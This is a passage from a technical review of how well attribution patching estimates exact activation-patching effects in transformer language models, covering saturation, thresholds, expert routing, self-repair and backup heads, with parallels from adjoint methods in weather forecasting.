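KL divergence is the extreme case. It is zero when the patched output matches the clean output and positive otherwise, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching at the clean run would therefore give every component a score of zero, however important it was. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) noted this limitation in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and used other metrics because of it. Conmy and colleagues had earlier recommended KL divergence for a search based on exact patches, where a zero gradient does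 not matter.

Near the clean run, KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities, so it is nearly quadratic for small changes, like the forecasters' error measure. The forecasters start away from the minimum and move towards it, which makes their estimate double the exact value. A patch into the clean run starts at the minimum, where the gradient is zero, so its estimate is zero. Taking the gradient at the patched run instead would give roughly double the exact value for a small change. The change in the table is large, and this estimate is more than three times the exact value.

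The slope of the log-probability with respect to L is 1 − p, which is close to zero when the model is confident. The model usually is confident on a clean run, so the gradient there makes damaging patches look harmless. Log-probability is a concave function of the logits for a vocabulary of any size, so if the logits respond linearly to a patch, the estimate is never lower than the exact change. It therefore understates falls in log-probability and overstates rises.

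The slope of the probability p with respect to the log-odds L is p(1 − p), which is small whenever the model is confident in either answer. This causes large errors when two prompts have opposite right answers and the model is confident on both. If L goes from 3 to −3, the probability falls by 0.91, but the gradient at either end gives a fall of only 0.27, so averaging the two estimates does not reduce the error.

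Some of the downstream curvature that Zhang and Wang measured must come from their use of log-probability, but it is hard to tell how much. On Gemma-2-2B, the average error for the five most important heads was 17% on a task with swapped names and 52% on completing facts. Both tasks used the same metric, but the model's confidence may have differed between them, and the perturbation in the facts task came from a random token.

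Logit difference is the safest of these metrics for a gradient estimate, but it can miss some effects. A patch that makes a third answer more likely lowers the log-probability of the right answer and may leave the logit difference unchanged. Exact patching would therefore rank components differently under the two metrics. Forecasters have the same difficulty. Todling calculated the impact of observations with three error measures, found important differences, and concluded that the ranking of observing systems is rather subjective.

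### Estimated and exact effects of edges

In 2023, Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They compared the estimates with the effects of exact patches in a four-layer, attention-only transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. They used a logit difference as the metric and took the gradient at the clean run. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching overestimated effects by a factor of two.

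The slope of 0.531 is low because the points are scattered, so it doesn't support the forecasters' factor of two. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that estimated and exact effects varied by almost the same amount. Swapping the axes would give a slope of about 0.51, and reading that as a scale factor would suggest that attribution patching makes effects look half as large as they are. If the main problem were that attribution patching doubled the effects, the points would lie close to a line and R² would be near 1.

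Individual edges provide better evidence of overestimation. As the activation for the edge with the largest estimate was moved gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the logit difference rose slightly along a concave curve, so the slope at the start overestimated the rise. The same was true of the other outliers. But these edges were chosen because their estimates were extreme, which favours overestimates, so the typical edge may behave differently.

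The quadratic explanation applies to a similar case but doesn't cover this one. A logit difference isn't quadratic, so the curvature must come from the network. A parabola that peaked at the corrupted activation would produce a factor of two, but there is no reason for the peak to be there. Data assimilation aims to minimise error, whereas nobody chooses a corrupted prompt to maximise the logit difference. A researcher could test the explanation by taking the gradient at the patched end of the curve, where it should be near zero if the explanation is right.

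The method found circuits even though it estimated effect sizes poorly. On two of three tasks, it recovered previously published circuits better than an automated search with exact patches. Picking out a circuit's edges requires only that the important ones tend to get larger scores. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores above 0.25 in absolute value.

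Newer results also show that estimates can rank heads fairly well while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. Zhang and Wang compared the rankings of heads by estimated and exact effect using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair is in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B's factual task, where the estimates for the most important heads had an error of 52%.

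Estimated and exact effects can also be nearly uncorrelated. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For one of them, π₀.₅, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089. The reported p-value of 0.49 implies about 60 comparisons, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.3, which would still be weak. For changes to direction words, attribution patching gave its largest positive estimate where the exact effect was negative. For other changes, it increasingly underestimated the effect in later layers, so it does not always overestimate by a constant factor.

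### Clean or corrupted base point

Gradients at the clean run and at the corrupted run estimate different quantities. Each estimates the effect of patching into the run where it is computed, and the exact effects of the two patches can differ.

Suppose the metric is the product xy of two components, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting x in the clean run lowers the metric by 1, as the clean gradient predicts. Restoring x in the corrupted run changes nothing because y is still 0, as the corrupted gradient predicts. The gradient with respect to x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and neither estimate contains any linearisation error.

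This also limits endpoint averaging in networks. An analysis increment changes the whole starting state, so the forecast from the analysis is the other end of the path. When a researcher patches one component into the clean run, the other end is the clean run with only that component changed, not the corrupted run. In the example, averaging the clean and corrupted gradients gives x an effect of −½, which is wrong for either patch. The averages for x and y add up to −1, the change from corrupting both, so the method divides a joint effect among components, as it does among observations. A correct average for one component requires a gradient from a run with that component patched, but that run's forward pass already gives the exact effect.

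Recent measurements don't show which base point gives smaller errors. Zhang and Wang say in their introduction that they take the gradient at the corrupted activation, but in their list of notation they take it at the clean one, so we can't assign their error figures to either with confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors on a single prompt shared a sign when they used clean-run gradients and a logit difference, which is a linear metric. A linear metric therefore evidently doesn't remove the bias that comes from the network.

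The metric and base point should therefore depend on the question. A researcher who wants to know what the clean run depends on should corrupt its components and take the gradient at the clean run, preferably of a logit difference. If the metric has to be a log-probability, the clean gradient is likely to produce false negatives, because it is small when the model is confident. The gradient at a less confident corrupted run tends to exaggerate effects instead, which does less harm in screening. But that gradient estimates which components restore the answer, and it can miss those, like x in the example, that matter only when the rest of the clean computation is in place.

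## Saturated attention, thresholds and switches

The softmax inside each attention head can make a gradient estimate inaccurate even when the metric is a logit difference. When a head gives nearly all of its weight to one token, small changes in its scores hardly alter the weights, so the gradients for its queries and keys are close to zero. A large patch can still shift the head's attention to a different token, and attribution patching will miss that change.

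The error is easy to calculate for a single query when a patch changes a single key. Let s be that key's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The key's attention weight is then a sigmoid:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose the patch moves s from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The slope of the sigmoid is w(1 − w), or about 0.0025 at s = 6, so the first-order estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.020, about 45 times too small. Adding the second-order term only brings it to −0.098. The gradient at the patched end gives −0.84, which is close because the curve is still fairly steep at −2. But if the patch had moved s to −6, the exact change would be −0.995, and the gradient at either end would give −0.03.

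The same problem arises when a patch changes several scores. If g_j is the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight on token j, the gradient with respect to the score of token t is

∂M/∂s_t = w_t (g_t − Σ_j w_j g_j).

When one token has all the weight, the weighted average equals that token's g_t, so its bracket is zero, and w_t is zero for every other token. Attribution patching can therefore miss a patch that makes a head attend to a token it had ignored, or stop attending to the token that had all the weight.

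### Recomputing the softmax

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues corrected this by computing the new attention weights exactly and linearising only the rest of the network. For query patches, they stored the queries from the corrupted run and the keys and attention weights from the clean run. They combined the corrupted queries with the clean keys to get the attention weights that each patch would produce. They then estimated each patch's effect by multiplying the change in these weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them.

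Keys are harder because patching one key changes a score for every query that can attend to it. Recomputing all those softmaxes separately for each of T keys would take a number of operations proportional to T³. But changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. The sigmoid gives the patched key's new weight, and the other weights all change by the same factor so that the total stays at 1. This takes a number of operations proportional to T², about a thousand times fewer for a 1,000-token prompt. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

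For a key patch, the correction amounts to multiplying each query's share of the original estimate by the ratio of the exact change in attention weight to its linear approximation. In the example above, that ratio is about 45.

A head's output is linear in its attention weights when the value vectors are fixed. The corrected estimate therefore equals the exact change in the head's output times the gradient with respect to that output. Its errors should resemble those of estimates for patching head outputs directly, but patching a key can change the head's output at many positions, which may make the estimate worse.

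Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B, using one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. They measured the exact effect of patching each query, key, value and head output, then compared the ranking by exact effect with the ranking by estimated effect. Without the correction, many queries and keys with large effects ranked far too low. For many of these, patching changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation was the cause. The correction removed many of these false negatives, and it helped more than their other change, which deals with effects that cancel. They compared only ranks, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the corrected effect sizes are. Even with both changes, the method did notably worse on a name-completion task when they patched clean values into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory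 explanation.

The correction covers only the softmax immediately after the patched query or key. If a patch to an early head changes the queries of a saturated head ten layers later, the gradient still has to pass through the later head's flat softmax. Modifying the softmax's gradient throughout the backward pass would cover such heads too. The correction recomputes the softmax instead of approximating its curvature, so Zhang and Wang aren't quite right to group it with fixes that rely on local curvature, though it does leave downstream curvature uncorrected. They left it out of their comparison of error rates because it works on different components.

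### Activation functions and layer normalisation

GELU and SiLU, the activation functions in the MLP layers of many language models, are nearly flat for large negative inputs and have a slope close to one for large positive inputs, so a neuron saturates only when it is off. ReLU, a simpler function, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The table shows how a neuron's output changes when a patch moves its input between −4 and 2.

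| Function | Patch to the input | Exact change in output | First-order estimate | Estimate with half the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −4 to 2 | 1.95 | −0.003 | −0.04 |
| SiLU | −4 to 2 | 1.83 | −0.32 | −0.91 |
| ReLU | −4 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 2 to −4 | −1.95 | −6.51 | −8.46 |
| SiLU | 2 to −4 | −1.83 | −6.54 | −5.64 |
| ReLU | 2 to −4 | −2 | −6 | −6 |

From the off side, the estimate misses the effect, and for SiLU it has the wrong sign because the function dips below zero before it rises. From the on side, the estimate is at least three times too large. Adding half the curvature helps little over such a distance. Most of the neuron patches that Zhang and Wang measured must have been shorter or closer to the bend, since the same correction removed more than half of the median error they found.

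Taking the gradient at the neuron's output avoids this error for patches to the neuron itself, but the effect of a patch to an earlier component still passes through the activation function. For the edge from an earlier component to a neuron, Kramár and colleagues proposed a remedy similar to the one for attention. It estimates the neuron's new input linearly, recomputes the neuron's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at the output. This takes no extra multiplications for single neurons, but many more for whole MLP layers.

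Qwen and Gemma models have gated MLP layers, which multiply the output of the activation function by a second value computed from the same residual stream. An upstream patch may both open the gate and change this second value. The gradient computed while the gate is closed leaves out the product of the two changes.

The error from layer normalisation depends mainly on the angle by which a patch turns the residual stream, and there is no flat region of this kind. Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass, and Kramár and colleagues worked out when that would help in a toy network consisting only of normalisation. Treating the factor as constant makes the estimate exact if the patched stream has the same length as the original. It also usually helps if the two streams are more than 60 degrees apart, but for small patches it mostly makes the estimate worse.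 They therefore expected it to be useful for patching whole residual streams but not for the heads and neurons they studied.

### Switches in weather models

A smoothly saturating function still has a small slope at the base point, but at a threshold, the derivative on one side may be unrelated to the function's behaviour on the other. Weather models contain many thresholds. For example, condensation starts when air becomes saturated with water vapour, and convection schemes switch on when a column of air meets a condition for instability. In *Physical processes in adjoint models*, Janisková distinguishes functions that jump, continuous functions whose slope changes abruptly, and very steep transitions, such as the one from stable to unstable air near the ground.

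Bao and Kuo (1995), in *On-off switches in the adjoint method*, showed that jumps and kinks cause no difficulty in theory as long as the perturbation doesn't change the grid points where switching occurs. In practice, they found kinks much easier to deal with. Tangent-linear models usually rely on the same condition, linearising the forecast at each time step and keeping every switch in the position it had in the unperturbed forecast.

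Zheng and Mu (2006), in *The effects of the model errors generated by discretization of "on-off" processes*, analysed a simple model that shows what this leaves out. The humidity of a parcel of moving air rises at a rate F. When it reaches a threshold, a sink switches on and removes moisture at a smaller rate G. If the parcel starts with extra humidity δ, it reaches the threshold earlier by δ/F, so the sink runs for longer and removes an extra Gδ/F. The final humidity is higher by

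δ(1 − G/F).

If F = 2 and G = 1.5, this is δ/4. A tangent-linear model that ignores the change in switching time gives δ instead.

### The dispute over differentiating through switches

In 1996, Xu developed a generalised adjoint that includes the change in switching time. *Local Nonlinearity and Linearization of On-Off Switches* (Xu, 2005) later summarised the idea: linearising a switch produces a delta function (an infinitely narrow pulse with a finite area) at the moment of switching. In the humidity example, this pulse subtracts the missing Gδ/F. Mu and Wang had meanwhile treated the pulse as an outside force acting on the perturbation, and Xu showed that the two methods give the same gradient.

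Other forecasters kept the switches fixed. Zheng and Mu list a 1997 paper by Zou among these studies. Xu (1998) responded to that paper in *Comments on "Tangent linear and adjoint of 'on–off' processes"*, and Zou (1998) answered in *Reply to "Comments on Tangent linear and adjoint of 'on–off' processes"*.

Whether fixing the switches is a mistake depends on which function one wants to differentiate. The physical process can switch at any moment, but a computer model can switch only at a time step. In the humidity example with time steps of 0.1, humidity rises by 0.2 per step before the threshold. Changing the starting humidity by an amount δ much smaller than 0.2 usually leaves the switch at the same step, and the final humidity then changes by exactly δ, as the fixed-switch model predicts. Increasing the starting humidity by 0.2 moves the switch one step earlier, which offsets 0.15 of the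 increase and leaves a net gain of only 0.05.

A graph of final humidity against starting humidity is therefore a sawtooth. Each tooth has a slope of 1, but the average slope over many teeth is 0.25. Holding the switches fixed gives the correct derivative of the code almost everywhere, but poorly estimates the effect of any perturbation that spans several teeth.

There are two ways to recover the average slope. Xu et al. (1998), in *Generalized adjoint for physical processes with parameterized discontinuities*, kept the ordinary time steps and introduced a "coarse-grain" linearisation. This linearisation can be checked only with finite perturbations, because a tiny one would give the slope of a single tooth. Zheng and Mu changed the forecast model so that it interpolates the switching time between steps, which greatly reduces the sawtooth. They tested this by trying to recover a known starting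 state from simulated observations. With ordinary switches, the minimisation often failed to converge and the result depended heavily on the first guess. They concluded that the adjoint method remains valid if the forecast model handles its switches properly.

Zhang et al. (2001), in *Examination of numerical results from tangent linear and adjoint of discontinuous nonlinear models*, studied a simple model and a widely used convection scheme, and were more optimistic about ordinary adjoints. The number of possible jumps in the measure they were minimising grows exponentially with the number of switches and time steps. Over small intervals the measure oscillated, but its gradient varied fairly smoothly and agreed with the measure's overall shape. The gradient could not predict the effect of a perturbation that crossed a switch, but they thought this agreement might explain why standard minimisation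 methods had worked well in many data assimilation experiments with switches.

Minimisation only needs a gradient to give a direction in which the error falls, and it can compute new gradients as it goes. In the humidity example, slopes of 1 and 0.25 both give the right direction. Attribution patching, however, uses the gradient once to estimate the size of an effect, and here the estimate would be four times too large. Success in data assimilation is therefore weak evidence that gradients estimate effects well across switches.

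Direct tests of effect sizes have had mixed results. Errico and Raeder (1999), in *An examination of the accuracy of the linearization of a mesoscale model*, compared linear and nonlinear forecasts for growing perturbations of significant size. The linearised model could be accurate even where moist processes mattered a great deal, especially if large-scale dynamics were also a strong influence, but it could be poor where convection dominated. They found the results encouraging for winter cyclones outside the tropics, but thought some of the approximations unsuitable for the tropics or for continents in summer if accurate numbers were needed. Errico's February cyclone, with its 17% error, is one of the favourable cases. Park and Droegemeier (1997), in *Validity of the tangent linear approximation in a moist convective cloud model*, modelled a single convective cloud and found that the linear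 solutions were highly sensitive to the size of the perturbation.

### Smoothing the physics

Weather centres usually avoid the problem by linearising a smoother version of the physics. Janisková, Thépaut and Geleyn (1999), in *Simplified and regular physical parametrizations for incremental four-dimensional variational assimilation*, built schemes for radiation, turbulence, mountain waves, convection and rain, and removed some of the thresholds, a step they called "regularization".

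Janisková illustrates the method with the rate at which cloud water turns into rain. The rate rises steeply near a critical amount of cloud water and then levels off. If the base point is on the steep part, the tangent-linear model predicts a huge increase in rain from a small increase in cloud water, while the nonlinear model predicts a small increase because the rate levels off. A gentler curve gives a better estimate, but it may describe rain less accurately, so forecasters have to compromise between linearity and realism.

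This kind of smoothing can determine whether a linear model is useful. In an example from Janisková and Lopez, a linearised scheme for the drag from mountains produced strong false changes in the wind after 12 hours. They kept the part of the scheme that represents mountains blocking low-level air and greatly reduced the rest. The linear forecast then agreed well with the difference between two nonlinear forecasts. The linear model needs regular upkeep, since a change to the forecast model can bring the noise back. Janisková found that including smoothed physics gave smaller errors than the simpler option of leaving the physics out.

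Interpretability researchers can also leave the forward pass unchanged and smooth only the derivative, but the smoothing has to be roughly as wide as the change the patch makes to the input. Suppose a ReLU unit's input moves from −4 to 2. The output rises by 2 over a distance of 6, an average slope of 0.33. The ReLU's derivative can be replaced with 1/(1 + e^(−z/b)), where z is the input and b sets the width. At −4, this gives a slope of 0.02 if b = 1 and 0.27 if b = 4. Smoothing just enough to remove the kink therefore misses most of the effect. In the rain scheme, the slope before smoothing is too large, not too small.

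### ReLU units

The gradient with respect to the input of an inactive ReLU unit is zero, although the gradient with respect to its output generally isn't, because later layers would respond if the unit came on. The unit's inactivity therefore poses no special problem for approximating the effect of patching its output. But if a patch to an earlier component switches the unit on, the gradient misses the effect that passes through the unit.

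If a patch takes a unit's input across zero, the error in the unit's estimated output equals the new input's distance from zero. In the table above, this is 2 for the patch that ends at 2 and 4 for the one that ends at −4. A patch that only just crosses zero causes a small error, and one that doesn't cross it causes no error from that unit.

The second derivative of a ReLU is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't indicate that a unit will cross its threshold, and adding the second-order term doesn't change the estimate. Zhang and Wang's error formula assumes that the metric is twice continuously differentiable along the patch, which is false if a ReLU unit crosses its threshold. They left the extra curvature from ReLU or top-k encoders in sparse autoencoders to future work.

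A wide layer may still behave smoothly at the scale of a patch. If thousands of units switch at different points along the way, their kinks can add up to a gentle curve. The local second derivatives of the units are still zero, so measuring this curvature requires gradients or outputs at points some distance apart, just as checking Xu's coarse-grain adjoint requires finite perturbations. This is an inference from the form of the function, and how often it matters in trained networks is an empirical question.

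### Sparse features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder calculates a score for each feature and sets most of the scores to zero. Some encoders do this with a ReLU. A top-k encoder keeps the k highest scores, and an encoder with a jump threshold keeps only scores above a set value. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's vector and adds up the results.

Thresholds don't affect the estimate for patching a feature directly. The feature's values in the two runs come from two exact forward passes, so the perturbation δ already includes any switching. The gradient with respect to the feature's value passes through the decoder and not the encoder, so it can be nonzero even when the feature is inactive. If the feature is inactive in both runs, δ is zero, so the estimate and the exact effect are both zero. Kramár and colleagues pointed out that sparsity can also make exact patching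 more practical. In some successful autoencoders for a layer of 500 neurons, only 10 to 20 features were active at each token, which leaves 20 to 50 times fewer components to patch.

A first-order estimate of how an earlier component affects the metric through a later feature can fail when that feature is inactive. The derivative of the feature's value with respect to its score is then zero, so the estimate misses the effect of any patch that would turn the feature on. With a jump threshold, even a tiny patch can cause a large error. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a patch raises the score from 0.9 to 1.1. The feature's value rises from 0 to 1.1, but the estimated change is zero. If a patch instead lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.9, the value falls by 1.1, but the estimated fall is only 0.2. Bao and Kuo's finding that steps are harder to handle than kinks should apply here too, because a jump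 threshold produces a step where a ReLU produces a kink.

In a top-k encoder, a feature can switch off without any change in its own score. Suppose k = 2 and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. Raising the third score to 3.1 switches the third feature on and the second off, so the values change from (5, 3, 0) to (5, 0, 3.1). The derivative at the original scores predicts no change in either feature. The effect on the metric may be small if the two features have similar decoder vectors, because the decoded activation then barely changes.

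How much these errors matter also depends on how researchers handle the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. They can add this part back as an error term. If they recompute it after each upstream patch, the features and the error term always add up to the activation the model would have had. The thresholds then can't distort the estimate of the total effect, and only shift credit to the error term from a feature that should have switched on. If researchers hold the error term at its original value, the thresholds become part of the computation and can make the estimated total wrong as well.

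### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In a common design, the router scores every expert, keeps the k with the highest scores, and applies a softmax to those k scores to get the weights for combining the experts' outputs.

The gradient with respect to an expert's score is zero if the router hasn't selected that expert. Some designs apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting and don't rescale the weights afterwards. The gradient is then not quite zero, because raising one expert's score lowers the weights of the others, but it still doesn't reflect what the unselected expert would have contributed, because the model never ran that expert on this token.

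The gradient misses patches that change the selection. Suppose a router picks the two highest-scoring of three experts, whose scores are 3, 2 and 1.95. At full weight, the experts would add 1, 2 and −2 to the logit difference. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, for a total of 1.27. A patch that raises the third score by 0.1 replaces the second expert with the third, and the total falls to 0.16. Attribution patching estimates the effect through this route as zero. Halving the patch size wouldn't reduce the error much unless it made the patch too small to change the selection.

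This is the same kind of jump as in a top-k encoder, but the switch is part of the model itself. There is no error term to restore the original computation, and swapping one expert for another replaces a whole MLP. But two experts may do nearly the same thing with a given token, and then swapping them has little effect. We can't tell from the definitions alone how often routing changes cause important false negatives.

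Comparing the experts selected in the clean and corrupted runs takes almost no extra computation, but it isn't a complete test. Patching one component changes only part of the residual stream, so it can produce a selection that appears in neither run. A more accurate test would apply the correction that Kramár and colleagues proposed for neurons, estimating the new router scores linearly and then repeating the selection exactly. If the selection changes, the new expert has to run on that token before anyone can estimate its contribution.

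## Cancellation, compensation and joint interventions

A component can affect the metric directly, when its output reaches the final layer through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that respond to that output. The exact effect combines the two, so if they have opposite signs, a small percentage error in one can be a large percentage error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. Overstating the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, and understating it by 10% gives 1.9. A first-order estimate can therefore be badly wrong even when the network is close to linear along every path.

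Kramár and colleagues attributed some false negatives among the neurons of Pythia-12B to this kind of cancellation. Their remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each of the network's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which removes only the paths through that layer. They then sum the absolute values of a component's L estimates and divide by L − 1, because the pass that drops the component's own layer always gives zero.

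Suppose the network has ten layers, the indirect effect in the example passes through a single later layer, and the ordinary estimate of the total effect is 0.1. Dropping that later layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight gives 0.1. The GradDrop score is 10.8/9 = 1.2, so the component is no longer a false negative. But if the ordinary estimate had been the correct value of 1, the score would have been 2. GradDrop is better suited to screening than to measuring effects, and it discards their sign. It needs L backward passes, or about half that if intermediate results are reused.

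To check whether cancellation caused the worst false negatives that GradDrop repaired, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for neurons that had any direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect is at least 11 times the total, so an error of 9% or less in the indirect effect can reduce the estimated total effect to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, but two of its indirect paths may have cancelled each other, and GradDrop can disrupt that kind of cancellation too.

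Such a close balance tends to occur only on particular prompt pairs, so GradDrop is less useful when absolute estimates are averaged over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend it only for single pairs.

### Self-repair

Direct and indirect effects often oppose each other because later components compensate for changes to earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that ablating one attention layer (replacing its output to remove its contribution) caused another layer to compensate, which researchers now call self-repair.

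Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many late heads across several model families, on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

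A gradient includes some of this compensation. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The gradient with respect to the first component's output also passes through the later component, so attribution patching gives 0.3x too, as long as the response is proportional to that output. This estimate differs from the direct effect, which is x, but has no linearisation error.

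Layer normalisation compensates in a similar way. Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up what remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they warned that the figure was rough. The gradient includes this response to first order.

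Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) provides the best evidence that compensation can be proportional. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer when it judged statements true or false. They moved these neurons step by step from their values on one statement towards their values on its opposite, and measured at each step how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer. If a backup switched on only after the main signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise.

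Instead, the contributions changed roughly linearly. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, of which 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three points predicted the contributions at two other points with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A completely linear network would behave the same way, so a gradient taken at the clean run should include most of this compensation, though Ahmad and colleagues did not test gradients. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off, so a gradient would overstate it there.

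They argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a coupling that already exists before any ablation. Their evidence is too limited to support that, because it comes from one task and from directions selected for promoting or suppressing words about truth. They also found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, which differs from Rushing and Nanda's results. The difference may come from the interventions, since swapping in values from a matched statement need not shorten the residual stream, while swapping in values from unrelated text usually does.

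### Dormant backups

A gradient can miss a backup that does nothing until another component fails. Suppose the metric is s + b − sb, where s is the main component and b the backup, and both equal 1 in the clean run. Both gradients are zero. Setting either component alone to 0 leaves the metric at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and individual exact effect in the intact model. When they do, no method that uses only these quantities can tell them apart.

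Gong and colleagues tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They then ranked the other heads by several scores and used AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each score picked out the eight backups.

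| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of ablating each head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Gradient estimate | Name movers removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in exact effect | Intact, then name movers removed | 0.941 |
| Growth in gradient estimate | Intact, then name movers removed | 0.938 |

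Gradients did almost as well as exact ablations when both used the two states, so linearisation was not the main problem. In the intact model, exact ablations did slightly worse than gradients. A researcher who checks every attribution score with an exact patch would therefore still miss these backups.

The two-state comparison requires the researcher to already know the main components. It also worked less well elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the average correlation between its rankings and a separate measure of repair was only about 0.12.

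Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same name circuit and found that seven responded linearly, all of them opposing the name movers. This is compatible with the backups' poor gradient scores. When a backup responds in proportion to a name mover, that response is part of the name mover's gradient, while the backup's own gradient measures only the effect of changing the backup itself. Attribution patching can therefore accurately estimate the net effect of removing a name mover and still rank the backup low.

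Other heads compensate by suppressing the answer less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that two heads that normally lower the logit of the predicted name accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were ablated. The backup heads instead compensated by raising the name's logit.

Softmax can produce a backup inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other token, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. The gradient with respect to each score is zero, even though neither of the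 first two tokens has all the attention.

### Patching several components together

When a researcher patches two components in the same layer, by δ₁ and δ₂, the combined effect is

Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂ + higher-order terms.

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the exact effects of the separate patches, and H₁₂ contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how the gradient for one component changes as the other component changes. In the backup example, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both zero and the mixed derivative is −1. Both perturbations are −1, so the last term is −1, which is the entire combined effect. Attribution patching and summing the exact separate effects both omit this term.

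The mixed term can also make the sum of the individual effects too large. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting either one to zero removes 180, so the individual effects sum to 360, but setting both to zero removes only 180.

Even in a linear network, the separate effects of interventions at different layers may not add up to their combined effect, because summing them counts any shared path twice. This is true of both exact effects and gradient estimates, so a mismatch doesn't always indicate curvature.

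In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used exact patches to measure the size of these interactions in GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 heads together lowered it by only 3.68, which is 2.5 less than the sum of the two separate effects and also less than the effect of corrupting the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was corrupted.

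The backup heads also differed. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they were not dormant. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated. A fifth head went from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

Interactions of this kind make it risky to assemble a circuit from the highest individual scores. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored the most important name mover in the corrupted run, the logit difference rose by 2.58. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, and the head's rank fell from 1st to 12th. The four backups that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, and between 15th and 128th when corrupted. Restoring heads also missed nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its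 position, because the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name for them to detect.

Using more similar prompts makes the interactions smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a component and the paths around it is at most the product of how far the component moves, how far the paths move, and the largest curvature between them. On a grammar task where the prompts differed in one word, the two patching directions ranked heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). On the name task with unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. But prompts that differ only slightly can also hide parts of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the heads that handle the repetition dropped out of the ranking.

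Searching exhaustively for interactions among larger groups is impractical, because 26 heads form about 67 million groups of two or more. Gong and colleagues instead removed the name movers and added to the circuit the eight heads whose effects grew most. This reduced the gap between the circuit's response and the full model's response to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

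### Removing observations from a forecasting system

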